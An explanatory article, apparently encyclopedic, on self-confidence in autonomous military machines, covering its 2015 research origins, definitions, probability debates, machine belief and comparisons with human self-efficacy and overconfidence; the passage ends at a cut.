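# Self-confidence in autonomous military machines and how it differs from human self-confidence

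## Autonomous machines under military orders

Machine self-confidence is an autonomous machine's own assessment of whether it can carry out a task people have assigned to it. The idea took shape around 2015, in research linked to the US Air Force and Navy. By then, engineers were building machines that could take on a whole job, but the people who would assign the jobs had no good way to tell beforehand which ones a particular machine could manage. Researchers began to ask whether a machine could do something comparable to a soldier voicing doubts about an order, and how useful its report would be.

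### Delegation and supervision

An autonomous machine is a machine or software agent that receives a task and chooses its own actions to complete it, whereas an automated machine performs a step that a person has already specified. Cruise control is automated because it holds a car at the speed the driver sets, while the driver still picks the road. An autonomous vehicle ordered to reach a village chooses its own route and speed, and when to stop under trees and wait.

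Ahmed, Bello and colleagues (2016), in *The 2015 AAAI Fall Symposium Series Reports*, distinguish automation from autonomy by saying that people relegate tasks to automation but delegate them to autonomous machines. They add that autonomy requires intelligence, but intelligence alone does not make a machine autonomous. For instance, a route planner may be very good at choosing routes without having the authority to drive a vehicle.

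When a person delegates a task to a machine, they know what the result should be, but not what the machine should do at each moment, as they would if they had automated a single step. This makes faults harder to spot. If a vehicle turns off the main road, for example, it may be malfunctioning or it may be making the best choice available, and an onlooker without the vehicle's information often cannot tell which.

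Militaries classify machines a little differently because their main concern is weapons. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. If the design also lets the operator step in and end an engagement, the system is "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A person steers a remotely operated platform from somewhere else.

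These categories depend on who picks the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, an Anduril drone that can fly an entire mission by itself. In the field, an operator has reportedly made the final decision on each target, so the drone counts as semi-autonomous. What a machine may do depends on policy as well as engineering. The term "autonomous weapon" has no agreed meaning, and in 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review its directive within 90 days. The directive contains the best-known American rules on military autonomy, but it does not cover unarmed platforms, even those that are autonomous in the ordinary sense, such as a truck that chooses its own route.

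The supervisor is the person who assigns the machine its task, watches it and can stop it. Writers on the subject often distinguish a human "in the loop", whose approval the machine needs before it acts, from a human "on the loop", who watches while the machine acts and intervenes if something goes wrong. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) observed in its call for papers for the 2015 symposium that the emphasis in both civilian and military systems had shifted from humans in the loop to humans on the loop.

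One reason for the shift is that a person on the loop can oversee more than one machine. Mark Draper of the Air Force Research Laboratory described the Air Force's research at a workshop (National Academies, *DoD R&D Efforts in Ground-Control Systems*, 2018). It began with the operators of a single uncrewed aircraft and moved on to a single operator in charge of several. Draper thought this arrangement had many advantages "when perfected", and named workload and managing attention as its major difficulties.

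A person who steers one vehicle can give it sixty minutes of attention in an hour. A person with eight vehicles has seven and a half minutes for each, and must spend part of that time working out which of them needs it. That person has no hope of reading the raw data from all eight. Grant Taylor, who spoke for the Army at the same workshop, described operations with several aircraft as "drowning in data, starved for information". Distance makes supervision harder. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* lists among a supervisor's problems that the machines work out of sight and that safe decisions about them depend on complex sensor readings. With robot swarms, which Christopher Miller discussed at the workshop, a person typically cannot address an individual robot.

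The supervisor of several machines has to know which ones need attention. A short report from each machine on how likely it is to succeed would help, if the reports were accurate. If all eight vehicles report high confidence whatever their chances, the supervisor learns nothing from the reports and may be worse off for believing them.

The number of people in this position is likely to grow. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment across the US forces. His department aims to establish the command on October 1, 2027, if Congress passes the necessary legislation, and each military department is introducing new occupational specialties for people who work with such machines (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months after the announcement, the leaders of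 the team preparing the command issued near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### A supply run

Suppose a supervisor orders an uncrewed vehicle to bring medical supplies to an outpost within an hour. Several roads lead there. An enemy patrol may be on one of them, and nobody on the supervisor's side knows where it is. Sensors along the roads detect passing traffic, but they do not cover every stretch and some may have failed. The vehicle chooses the road and the speed, and decides whether to wait or turn back. The supervisor has other vehicles to look after and does not know in detail how this one plans its route. The task succeeds if the supplies reach the outpost within the hour and the patrol does not catch the vehicle.

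The case resembles a civilian one that researchers on machine self-confidence have used for years. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous truck that must deliver doughnuts while avoiding a motorcycle gang that would steal them. Here too, the pursuers' position is unknown, and ground sensors give clues to it. The truck can take a longer route past the sensors to find out where the gang is, or it can head straight for the destination and risk an encounter. Before the truck leaves, a human dispatcher who knows little about how it works decides whether it should go.

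Israelsen and colleagues note that a truck able to deliver doughnuts could just as well deliver medical supplies, because the cargo does not make the driving harder. But a new condition on the driving, such as an order to save fuel or obey every speed limit, could cause a truck to fail if its designers hadn't planned for it. The supply vehicle's one-hour limit is such a condition, so a machine that nearly always reaches the outpost may still be a poor choice if it nearly always takes ninety minutes.

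Armies already send uncrewed vehicles on errands like this in large numbers. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) gives monthly counts from DELTA, the Ukrainian military's combat information system: ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. The counts include missions steered by a distant driver as well as those steered by the robot's own software, so they don't measure autonomy. These errands are also dangerous. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drone units hit more than 3,000 Russian ground robots between January and mid-September, over 500 of them in August.

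The supervisor wants the vehicle's assessment before departure, when the plan is still easy to change. The supervisor can wait ten minutes for a fresh sensor report, load half the supplies onto a second vehicle, ask for an aircraft, or radio the outpost to check whether the one-hour limit is firm. Twenty minutes into the trip, most of these options are gone. A vehicle that turns back then has used a third of the time and has been within the patrol's reach throughout. If the enemy is jamming the radio, the vehicle may never receive the order to turn back.

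A supervisor judging alone might do well enough with a human driver, because people are practised at watching someone do one thing and guessing what else that person can do. Israelsen and colleagues argue that this skill does not carry over to machines, which succeed and fail in ways that people do not. A person who has driven a mountain road in the dark can probably drive it in the rain, but an autonomous vehicle that has done the same may fail in the rain because wet tarmac interferes with its cameras, a weakness its night-time performance would not have revealed.

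The designers cannot settle the question in advance either. Israelsen and colleagues divide the influences on a machine's success into those its designers took into account and those they did not. The truck's designers allowed for the layout of the roads and the gang's usual habits, but they may not have considered how freak weather affects the sensors. The onboard computer also may not be powerful enough to find a good route in every situation. The machine will probably perform as intended while the designers' assumptions hold, but if one fails, the chances of success drop, often steeply, and the person at the gate may not know that anything has changed.

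A wrong guess does harm in either direction. If the supervisor relies on the vehicle too much, the patrol captures the medicine. If the supervisor relies on it too little, a vehicle that would have arrived stays at the gate and the wounded wait. A machine that always reported low confidence would therefore be no safer than one that always reported high confidence, because the harm would fall on the outpost instead.

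### Where the idea came from

The foreword to *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from the office of the US Air Force's chief scientist, held that uncrewed systems and autonomous software offered significant advantages against new adversaries. Draper's account of machine self-confidence starts from a more practical concern. His group at the Air Force Research Laboratory was considering how much operators who receive a machine's recommendations can tell about its fitness for the task. Draper gave the workshop three questions that a recommendation raises: whether the machine is confident that its solution is a good one, whether it knows if it received all the inputs it needed, and whether it knows if some of the information is badly out of date.

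When the supply vehicle recommends the northern road, the supervisor has three separate questions to consider. The first is whether that road is the best choice given the vehicle's map and sensor reports. The second is whether those reports are complete. If two of the northern sensors have sent nothing since morning, a planner that was not built to tell a dead sensor from an empty road may confuse the two. The third is whether the reports are current. If the patrol was last seen forty minutes ago and drives at 30 kilometres an hour, it could now be 20 kilometres from that spot. The vehicle might correctly calculate a 95 per cent chance of arrival from such data, and the supervisor would still be wrong to act on the number.

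Draper said his group "started toying" with the idea and gave some funding to Miller, of the company Smart Information Flow Technologies, and to Mary Cummings of Duke University. Miller used his share to hold a couple of workshops. Israelsen and colleagues credit the original notion to a 2015 paper by Andrew Hutchins, also of Duke, and colleagues, *Representing Autonomous Systems' Self-Confidence through Competency Boundaries*. A competency boundary is the limit of the conditions in which a machine is competent at a task. In that first version, human experts assigned the self-confidence values for each scenario beforehand, as *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) notes, so the machine was hardly assessing itself.

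Miller, Cummings and Hutchins were among the organisers of the symposium "Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems", which AAAI held in Arlington, Virginia, on November 12–14, 2015. In the call for papers, the organisers asked what self-confidence means for an autonomous system, what influences it, how a machine can compute it, and how the machine should communicate it to people.

The organisers grouped the contributions under three themes. "Competence" concerned how a machine can tell whether a situation is within its competency boundary or about to cross it. "Information adequacy" covered Draper's second and third questions, which ask whether the machine has the data and knowledge to assess the situation and plan a response. "Quantification and expression" covered how to calculate self-confidence and present it to users, and led to a dispute over whether a machine's report must always be honest.

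Danette Allen and Kalmanje Krishnakumar of NASA talked about missions that no human crew could fly, such as exploring Jupiter's icy moons, where signals take so long that a machine must operate on its own. Jeffrey Morrison of the Office of Naval Research saw a more modest role for autonomy in defence. He argued that military decisions change faster and less predictably, so autonomy should bring people close to the right decision and leave them to make it. On that view, the supply vehicle's self-assessment mainly helps the supervisor. On the missions the NASA speakers described, the machine would often have to act on its assessment before anyone on Earth could read it.

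None of the four questions in the call covers how to find out whether a machine's self-confidence is justified, though a supervisor would surely raise this early. The discussion in Arlington came close to it. Ahmed and colleagues report that participants wondered whether future machines would need certification much as pilots need licences, with exams for knowledge and practical tests for skill. They also concede that the work had "barely begun to scratch the surface".

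dblp's *AAAI Fall Symposia 2015* (2015), a bibliography of the proceedings, lists eight papers from the meeting. Most deal with particular technical problems, among them robots that pick parts out of bins, aircraft controllers that learn in flight, and programs that interpret language. William Kennedy, Ciara Sibley and Joseph Coyne asked the military version of the question in *Self-Confidence of Autonomous Systems in a Military Environment*, which considers what self-confidence should be in a machine that serves under orders, partly by comparison with the training of recruits.

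## What machine self-confidence means

### The standard definition

Most researchers in the field use the same definition, with small changes of wording. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) defines machine self-confidence as a machine's perceived ability to achieve the goals people assign to it within "a defined region of autonomous behavior". This assessment must allow for uncertainty about the world, the machine's own state, and how well the machine reasons and carries out its plans.

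The word "perceived" makes self-confidence an estimate, which can be wrong. If a flood has carried away a bridge that is still on the supply vehicle's map, the vehicle may rate its chances highly, and it is still self-confident. A definition limited to correct estimates would exclude a machine's mistakes about itself, which a supervisor has most reason to worry about.

The supervisor wants supplies to reach the outpost within the hour and the vehicle to avoid capture. Planning software works from rewards, which are numbers that designers attach to events, and looks for the actions with the highest expected total. In the 2018 paper, a ground vehicle leading a convoy away from a pursuer loses 1 point for every time step on the road, loses 1,000 if it is caught, and gains 1,000 for getting out. In their later doughnut-truck problem, Israelsen and colleagues deduct 100 points per step instead.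 A vehicle that loses 1 point per step can hide behind a barn for a hundred steps and lose only a tenth of the penalty for capture, but at 100 points per step, ten steps of hiding equal the whole penalty, which favors hurrying. Either vehicle could be confident of a good score and still fail to do what the supervisor wanted, because the supervisor never saw the numbers. A machine's self-confidence therefore has to cover whether its rewards match its orders.

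The "defined region" limits the assessment to conditions in which people have allowed the machine to act by itself. Statements about competence can be very specific, as in Israelsen and colleagues' example of a truck that can avoid the gang over a range of 80 km, with 200 kg of doughnuts, at no more than 50 km/h, while the road sensors are between 0 and 30 °C. For the supply vehicle, the region might be the mapped roads between the depot and the outpost in daylight. High self-confidence in that region would not show whether the vehicle could cross fields at night. The region may also differ from the competency boundary, because people set the region, while the boundary depends on what the vehicle can do. Heavy rain, for example, can shrink the boundary while the region stays the same.

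Uncertainty about the world includes uncertainty about the patrol's position. The sensors in the convoy problem can give false alarms, so even a fresh report leaves some doubt. The machine can also be uncertain about its own state, including its position, battery and computer. The vehicle's estimate of its position may be off by fifty metres, causing it to take the wrong turning at a fork. Its designers may also have assumed that the onboard processor would stay cool enough to work properly, but it can overheat on a hot, humid day.

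Uncertainty about reasoning would remain even if the vehicle had a perfect map and the patrol's exact location. Searching every possible sequence of moves takes too long, so planners take shortcuts, and a shortcut that works on one map may fail on another. Israelsen and colleagues tested this in simulation by changing how many moves ahead a planner looked. On a small road network, planners that looked six to ten moves ahead all did about equally well. On a larger network, planners that looked seven or ten moves ahead did far worse than one that looked 25 ahead. A planner that looked only one move ahead did surprisingly well there, possibly because those that looked seven or ten ahead looked far enough to detect danger and hesitate, but not far enough to find a way around it. A vehicle's good record on the small network would therefore not justify the same confidence on the large one.

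Poor reasoning can also be mistaken for a hard task. In another of their simulations, the planner had not finished its plan, and every outcome it predicted fell below the acceptable level. The low score was correct for that plan, but it resulted from the unfinished planning, not the roads. A supervisor who saw only the score might call off the run, when it would have been better to give the computer more time.

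### Five notions it is easily confused with

*Probability of success.* Suppose two vehicles each put their chance of arrival at 50 per cent. The first has made the trip 200 times and arrived 100 times. The second has made no trips, and its figure is a starting value set by a designer. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of success by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of trips, then dividing the first total by the second. Both vehicles start at 50 per cent by this rule. If each then makes one successful trip, the first vehicle's estimate rises to 50.2 per cent and the second's to 67 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes the balance of evidence, which is how far it favours one answer over another, from its weight, which is how much of it there is. The two estimates have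 the same balance at the start, but the first has more weight behind it. A probability of success reflects only the balance, so a useful report of self-confidence would also include the weight.

*Output confidence* is the score a model attaches to a single answer. Suppose the vehicle's camera software sorts pictures of the ground into tarmac, gravel and mud, and its training pictures included no ice. It may label a sheet of ice "tarmac, 99 per cent", because software of this kind divides 100 per cent among the labels it has, and smooth grey ice looks much more like tarmac than like gravel or mud. The score compares the three labels and does not measure how unusual the picture is. AAAI's announcement of its 2015 symposia described a similar problem in medicine, where a model trained on data from ordinary hospitals should raise a warning if someone installs it in a children's hospital.

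Output confidence also covers only a single classification, while a task can depend on many. If a trip depends on 100 such classifications, and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the software gets all of them right on only about 37 per cent of trips.

*Actual competence.* Israelsen and colleagues stress that a machine's self-confidence, whether high or low, is not evidence of its own accuracy, because it is based largely on the machine's own version of the task. In 2018 they compared the problem to sport. A capable athlete may know from the score that the game is out of reach, while a weaker one may be too naive to judge the position. Likewise, an excellent planner will correctly forecast failure on a map with no safe road, while a poor planner may wrongly forecast success. A supervisor who took these forecasts as a measure of skill would send the good planner for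 repair and keep using the poor one.

*Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) defines trust as a psychological state in which someone willingly depends on another party after considering its characteristics. It adopts a scheme with four components, two of which have little to do with the particular machine: a person's general readiness to depend on such machines, and a belief that regulations make it safe to do so. News of a crash in another unit can therefore lead a supervisor to keep the vehicle at the gate even though the vehicle's self-confidence has not changed.

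People's reports of their own trust can also mislead. Israelsen and Ahmed cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise users' stated trust, but their use of the system did not match that stated trust.

A machine can be certain of an outcome and still have low self-confidence. If a vehicle must arrive within an hour, and snow has closed every road except one that takes eighty minutes at full speed, the vehicle is completely certain that it will be late, and its self-confidence is as low as it can be. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2018) includes a computed case of this kind, in which every outcome predicted for a delivery truck fell below the acceptable minimum and the truck scored −1, the bottom of the scale. The paper also distinguishes ignorance from expected failure. On its illustrative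 scale for past experience, a vehicle new to the task scores 0, and one that has already done badly on the same roads scores below 0.

A machine can also be self-confident while uncertain about a great deal. The supply vehicle may be unable to determine which of two roads the patrol is on. That uncertainty does not threaten the task if the vehicle could spot the patrol early on either road, turn round and still arrive within the hour.

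### Whether a probability of success would be enough

The organisers of the 2015 symposium held that a report of self-confidence goes "above and beyond" a probability of success because it summarises how robust the machine's ability is given its uncertainties. Israelsen and colleagues point out, for example, that a machine with a high probability of success may be likely to succeed only barely.

Suppose one vehicle expects to reach the outpost in 58 minutes, with a standard deviation of one minute, and another expects to take 40 minutes, with a standard deviation of ten. If the times follow a bell curve, both have a 97.7 per cent chance of arriving within the hour. Then suppose mud adds three minutes to each trip, which neither vehicle allowed for. The 40-minute vehicle's chance falls to 95.5 per cent, and the 58-minute vehicle's falls to 16 per cent. A supervisor who had seen only the two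 identical percentages would not have known that a short delay could affect the vehicles so differently.

A good argument for relying on probability alone is that a probability computed with every uncertainty included would already contain whatever self-confidence was supposed to add. On this view, the supervisor should have asked for more probabilities, because the two vehicles differed in their predicted arrival times and probabilities can describe the spread of those times. A vehicle that had reason to suspect mud should have allowed for it before calculating.

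Artificial intelligence researchers argued over a general version of this point in the 1980s. They agreed that a program might be uncertain whether an event would happen (first-order uncertainty). They disagreed over whether it needed a separate way to represent uncertainty about how good its own probability estimate was (second-order uncertainty). Some proposed assigning probabilities to probabilities, and others proposed replacing single probabilities with intervals.

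In *Higher Order Probabilities*, the philosopher Henry Kyburg (2013) argues that second-order probabilities are unnecessary because they can always be combined with first-order ones into a single probability. Suppose the supply vehicle gives three-quarters weight to a model of the patrol in which its chance of arrival is 60 per cent, and one-quarter weight to a model in which the chance is 20 per cent. Its overall chance must be the weighted average, 50 per cent, since otherwise a gambler could offer it a set of bets that exploited the inconsistency. If the supervisor has to choose now between sending the vehicle and holding it, only the average matters. But Kyburg also says that second-order probabilities reflect a willingness to revise the first-order ones when new evidence comes in, which is important to a supervisor who can still wait for evidence.

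The computer scientist Judea Pearl reached a similar conclusion and explained more about where such confidence comes from. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl, 2013) compares an ordinary coin with one made in the basement of a dishonest gambler. Both have a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. For the gambler's coin, Pearl assigns an 80 per cent chance that it is fair, a 10 per cent chance that it lands heads six times in ten, and a 10 per cent chance that it does so four times in ten. The average is still 50 per cent, but the estimate would change if anyone found out how the gambler made the coin. The estimate for the ordinary coin would hardly change, because no likely discovery bears on it. On this account, confidence in an estimate is its steadiness across the possible states of the event's causes. Anyone who has written down those causes and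 their probabilities can calculate this steadiness without extra notation. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) sums up the position that higher-order probabilities exist but derive entirely from the original model.

In Pearl's account, second-order uncertainty shows the supervisor where more information could improve a decision. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the patrol is on the northern road. The vehicle has a 10 per cent chance of arriving by that road if the patrol is there and a 90 per cent chance if it is elsewhere, which makes 50 per cent overall. A farm track also offers a 50 per cent chance, because the patrol never goes there but the vehicle gets stuck in a ford half the time, and nothing anyone could learn beforehand would show whether it will. If the vehicle must leave at once, the two routes look equally good. If it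 can wait ten minutes, a sensor report could change the northern road's probability to 90 or 10 per cent, but it would not change the track's. The supervisor therefore has a reason to check the northern road before deciding, which the overall probabilities alone would not show.

Pearl argues that an estimate is not firm merely because nothing is going to change it. His example is a patient who has a 10 per cent chance of stomach cancer and refuses to answer any questions. The doctor will get no answers that could change the figure, but has no more reason to be sure of it than with a patient who talks freely. Similarly, a broken radio does not make the supply vehicle's estimate for the northern road any firmer.

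Another school holds that unknown odds should sometimes affect a choice even when no more information is coming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its best-known example, from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices, since the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. Supporters of imprecise probabilities therefore represent a state of belief by a set of assignments, in which the chance of blue ranges from zero to two thirds.

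This supports a separate place for second-order uncertainty only if it is reasonable to dislike unknown odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, whom the encyclopedia cites, explain the dislike as a habit carried over from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet on unknown odds may well have an advantage. The habit may be a mistake in a laboratory, but it looks sensible on the supply run, because the patrol's leader chooses where to wait and may have picked the northern road knowing that supply vehicles tend to use it.

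The argument that a complete probability would be enough is weaker in its assumption that the probability can be complete. Pearl acknowledges that how firm an estimate looks depends on what the modeller includes. If the model of a coin toss contained every detail of the coin's flight, the prediction would swing between 0 and 100 per cent with each small change in the throw. Pearl also repeats the statistician Bruno de Finetti's warning that someone can make an estimate look as firm or as shaky as they like by cleverly choosing the list of contingencies. Pearl's remedy is to count causes of the event and leave out its consequences, but this doesn't help with a cause that nobody thought of. If the supply vehicle's model has no entry for a washed-out bridge, its estimate will look firm because it ignores that risk.

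Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that their own methods share this limitation, since a machine can at best detect what its designers built it to look for. They add that checking every assumption separately doesn't solve the problem, because there may be so many assumptions that the checks would take more computing than the original decision.

Uncertainty about reasoning is harder still to include. Probability theory defines how a reasoner's estimates should fit together, on the assumption that the reasoner can work out their consequences. A planner that runs out of time has not worked them out, and its model of roads and patrols doesn't account for that failure. Israelsen and colleagues account for it by running a planner they trust on many practice maps, training a second model to predict how well that planner would do on a new map, and comparing the performance of the vehicle's own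 planner with that prediction. The prediction could also be wrong, but using it is better than making no allowance for the failure.

The reply is right about an ideal machine, whose probability estimate would include everything. No real vehicle calculates such a probability, so the organisers are right about the machines that engineers can build. A report of self-confidence is useful if it tests some of the assumptions behind the vehicle's ordinary estimate and indicates how much that estimate might change. Self-confidence is not a different kind of quantity from probability, and a machine with a better model of itself would need such a report less.

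### Whether a machine can believe it will succeed

A "perceived" ability seems to require someone who perceives it, and a person's self-confidence is a kind of belief. Whether the supply vehicle can believe it will reach the outpost depends on what a belief is.

One answer defines belief by its function. A belief about the weather is a state that changes more or less reliably with the weather and affects what its owner does, such as taking an umbrella. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued in the 1970s that on this basis even a thermostat has a few simple beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. On this view, a machine would believe something about its own ability if it had a state that tracked that ability and guided its actions. Pearl's treatment of probability fits this view. He interprets a statement of an event's probability as a report of the result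 of a procedure for assessing the event, and a program can run such a procedure as well as a person can.

The philosopher John Searle replied that thermostats plainly have no beliefs, and that a theory that says they do no longer explains what it was supposed to explain. Critics of the functional answer usually argue that the machine lacks either understanding or experience. The supply vehicle has numbers for "outpost" and "captured" but does not grasp what an outpost is or why capture matters, and it presumably feels nothing when it doubts itself.

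A vehicle that gives itself an 80 per cent chance of success may not be making a different sort of estimate from a human driver's just because it lacks a feeling of confidence. The mathematician George Boole denied in 1854 that any number could measure the strength of an expectation, regarded as an emotion (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If he was right, a driver who gives herself an 80 per cent chance is not measuring a feeling either.

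The objection from understanding is more serious, because a state that tracks ability and guides action in a narrow range of cases can fail to do either outside that range. A driver who understands what the medicine is for will see that arriving with broken vials is a failure, even if nobody mentioned vials. A vehicle whose model includes only time and capture will classify the same run as a success.

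A thermostat fails the functional test for self-confidence, even if it passes the one for beliefs about the room. It has a state that tracks the temperature and switches the heating on and off, but none that tracks whether the heating can warm the room. If someone leaves a window open in January, the thermostat will keep the heating on all night, and nothing in it will register that it can't reach the set temperature.

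A planner can come much closer. Suppose the supply vehicle simulates a thousand trips before leaving, finds that 620 succeed, and asks for help because this is below the 80 per cent threshold its designers set. If a damaged wheel enters the calculation, the count drops and the vehicle behaves differently. It then has a state that tracks its ability, within the limits of its model, and guides its action. Not every system in the field does both. In the first version of the idea, human experts supplied the values. The later framework of Israelsen and colleagues computes the values from the machine's own planning. These values guide the supervisor, but Israelsen and colleagues note that the framework does not yet use them to change the machine's behaviour. By a strict functional test, such a machine produces evidence about its ability but does not act on a belief about it.

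A language model, which generates text by predicting what comes next, presents the opposite difficulty. It can easily produce the sentence "I am confident that I can do this" because people have written many like it, so the sentence alone does not show whether the model is confident. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers of probability distinguish a belief from what the believer says when questioned and from the believer's own access to the belief, and all three can differ. A model might have an internal state that tracks its chance of success but produce sentences that do not match it, or it might have no such state and still produce sentences that happen to sound right.

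Tests can help tell these cases apart. If researchers take away a tool the model needs, such as a map, its stated confidence should fall on the tasks that require the map and stay the same on the rest. If its confidence guides its actions, the model should also ask for help or decline more often on those tasks. A model that passed would have beliefs about its own ability in the functional sense, though Searle's objection to calling them beliefs in the full sense would still apply. The functional sense is enough for the decision at the gate, because the supervisor needs a state that tracks what the machine can do, whether or not the machine understands it.

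## Human self-confidence and how a machine's differs

A soldier driving medical supplies to the outpost also has some idea of whether she will get there. Ahmed and colleagues note that the themes of the 2015 symposium, from competence to the expression of confidence, matter for people as well as machines. But she judges her chances differently from the vehicle's planner, and her judgment may affect how well she drives.

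### Self-efficacy

The closest concept in psychology to machine self-confidence is self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can perform a particular task. In *Self-efficacy*, Bandura (1977) argued that very different treatments for phobias worked because each raised patients' belief that they could cope. He distinguished this belief from the expectation that an action will have a certain result. The driver may be sure that averaging 50 km/h on the northern road will get her to the outpost in time, but doubt that she can keep up that speed in the dark. The standard definition of machine self-confidence includes both, because the supervisor wants to know whether the supplies will arrive, and a mistake of either kind can stop them.

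Bandura held that people's beliefs in their own abilities differ in how difficult a task they cover, how widely they apply to other tasks, and how well they survive bad experiences. A weak belief collapses after a failure or two, much as a vehicle's confidence estimate shifts easily when it is based on few trips. But a person can also hold a strong belief on very little evidence.

Bandura describes four main sources of self-efficacy. The most influential is a person's own record. Successes raise self-efficacy and repeated failures lower it, especially early on, though overcoming a failure through effort can make a person more persistent. Watching others succeed has a weaker effect, and phobic patients gained more from watching someone struggle and then manage than from watching an expert do it with ease. Persuasion is easy to try, but the next bad experience can wipe out its effect. People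 also treat their bodily state as evidence, so someone who notices their heart pounding expects to do worse.

How an experience affects a person's self-efficacy depends on how they interpret it. A success that came easily raises self-efficacy more than one that took great effort, and a success that the person credits to outside help may hardly raise it.

According to Bandura, self-efficacy affects which tasks people take on, how hard they work at them and how long they keep going. He thought that, besides this belief, people need the skills and a reason to act. In *Self-efficacy mechanism in human agency*, Bandura (1982) wrote that people with the right knowledge and skills still often perform below their best, because their judgement of themselves affects how they act on what they know.

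### Confidence in a decision

Experimental psychologists and neuroscientists often study a narrower kind of self-confidence, how sure people are of a choice they have just made. Fleming and Daw, in *Self-evaluation of decision-making*, define this confidence as a person's degree of belief that the choice was correct. It differs from the person's overall uncertainty about the situation. At a junction of four roads, a driver may assign each road a probability of being the right one, but her confidence in her choice is only the probability she assigns to the road she took.

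In the simplest model, one internal signal produces both the choice and the confidence. Suppose the driver's impression of a fork is a number that averages +1 when right is correct and −1 when left is correct, with a standard deviation of one, and she turns right whenever the number is above zero. If both directions were equally likely beforehand, a value of 0.5 gives her 73 per cent confidence and a value of 2 gives her 98 per cent. Her confidence can never fall below 50 per cent, because if it did she would have turned the other way. Yet people often realise they have made a mistake before anyone tells them, sometimes almost as they make it.

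Fleming and Daw explain this by treating the signal behind a choice and the signal behind the confidence in it as related but not identical. A person works out her confidence much as she would judge somebody else's choice. In their notation, confidence is P(a = d | X_conf, a, Σ), where a is the choice, d is the correct direction, X_conf is the signal behind the confidence, and Σ describes how noisy the two signals are and how strongly they are correlated.

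Suppose the driver turns right and then gets another reading of −1, independent of the one that made her turn. Taken alone, the new reading leaves a 12 per cent chance that right was correct. But she also knows that she chose right, and her choices at such forks are correct 84 per cent of the time. Together, these facts put the chance at 42 per cent. She thinks she has probably made a mistake, but she still counts her own action as evidence that right was correct.

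The same account explains why people's skill and self-assessment may not match. People with blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the visual cortex, can make some visual choices well above chance but cannot tell how well they are doing. In a later review, Fleming extends the idea to choices that people have not yet made. Confidence in these choices depends on people's models of the world and of their own minds, either of which can be inaccurate.

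That brings decision confidence close to the standard definition of machine self-confidence, which includes uncertainty about the world and about the machine's own reasoning. Israelsen and colleagues cite such research and note the resemblance. They train one model to predict how well a planner will do on a new map, and that model plays the same role as Fleming and Daw's onlooker.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

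Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), found that researchers had used "overconfidence" to mean three different things. About 64 per cent of the empirical studies concerned overestimation, which means rating one's own performance, ability or chance of success too highly. A driver who expects to take 45 minutes and takes 60 has overestimated herself. About 5 per cent concerned overplacement, which means wrongly believing oneself better than others. The driver has overplaced herself if she thinks she is the fastest in her unit and half the others are faster. About 31 per cent concerned overprecision, which means being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. If she is certain that the trip will take between 44 and 46 minutes, she is probably overprecise, whether her guess turns out high or low.

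Overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate their scores but believe they did worse than others. In a study that Moore and Healy cite, students gave themselves on average a 6 per cent chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. On easy tasks, people underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others.

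Moore and Healy attribute the pattern to people having imperfect information about their own performance after a test and worse information about everyone else's. Suppose a student expects an average score of 5 out of 10 and then sits a hard quiz on which she and everyone else score 1. She feels that she scored 1, but she knows that such feelings can be wrong, so she moves her estimate of her own score only three quarters of the way, to 2. Her feeling is weaker evidence about the others, so she moves her estimate of their scores only halfway, to 3. She has overestimated her score by a point and also thinks that she did worse than the others. If everyone scores 9 on an easy quiz, she puts herself at 8 and the others at 7.

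In this explanation, the estimates follow from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, and not from vanity. A machine that reasoned correctly from imperfect information would therefore show the same pattern. On an unusually difficult map, the supply vehicle would tend to rate its chances a little too high. A supervisor who looked only at its record on difficult maps would wrongly conclude that the designers had built in a bias.

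Overprecision is harder to explain away. When researchers ask people for ranges that they are 90 per cent sure contain the right answer, the ranges contain it less than half the time. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, which calls overprecision the most durable form of overconfidence, measured it through behaviour. The researchers penalised overestimates more than underestimates, or the reverse, and people shifted their guesses less than they should have, given what they knew.

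### Person and machine compared

The driver cannot make the same attempt twice, because by her second trip along the northern road she is more practised or more tired. The vehicle's software can start a thousand simulated trips from exactly the same state, and a crash in one does not affect the next. This difference is one of principle, because it comes from the nature of software.

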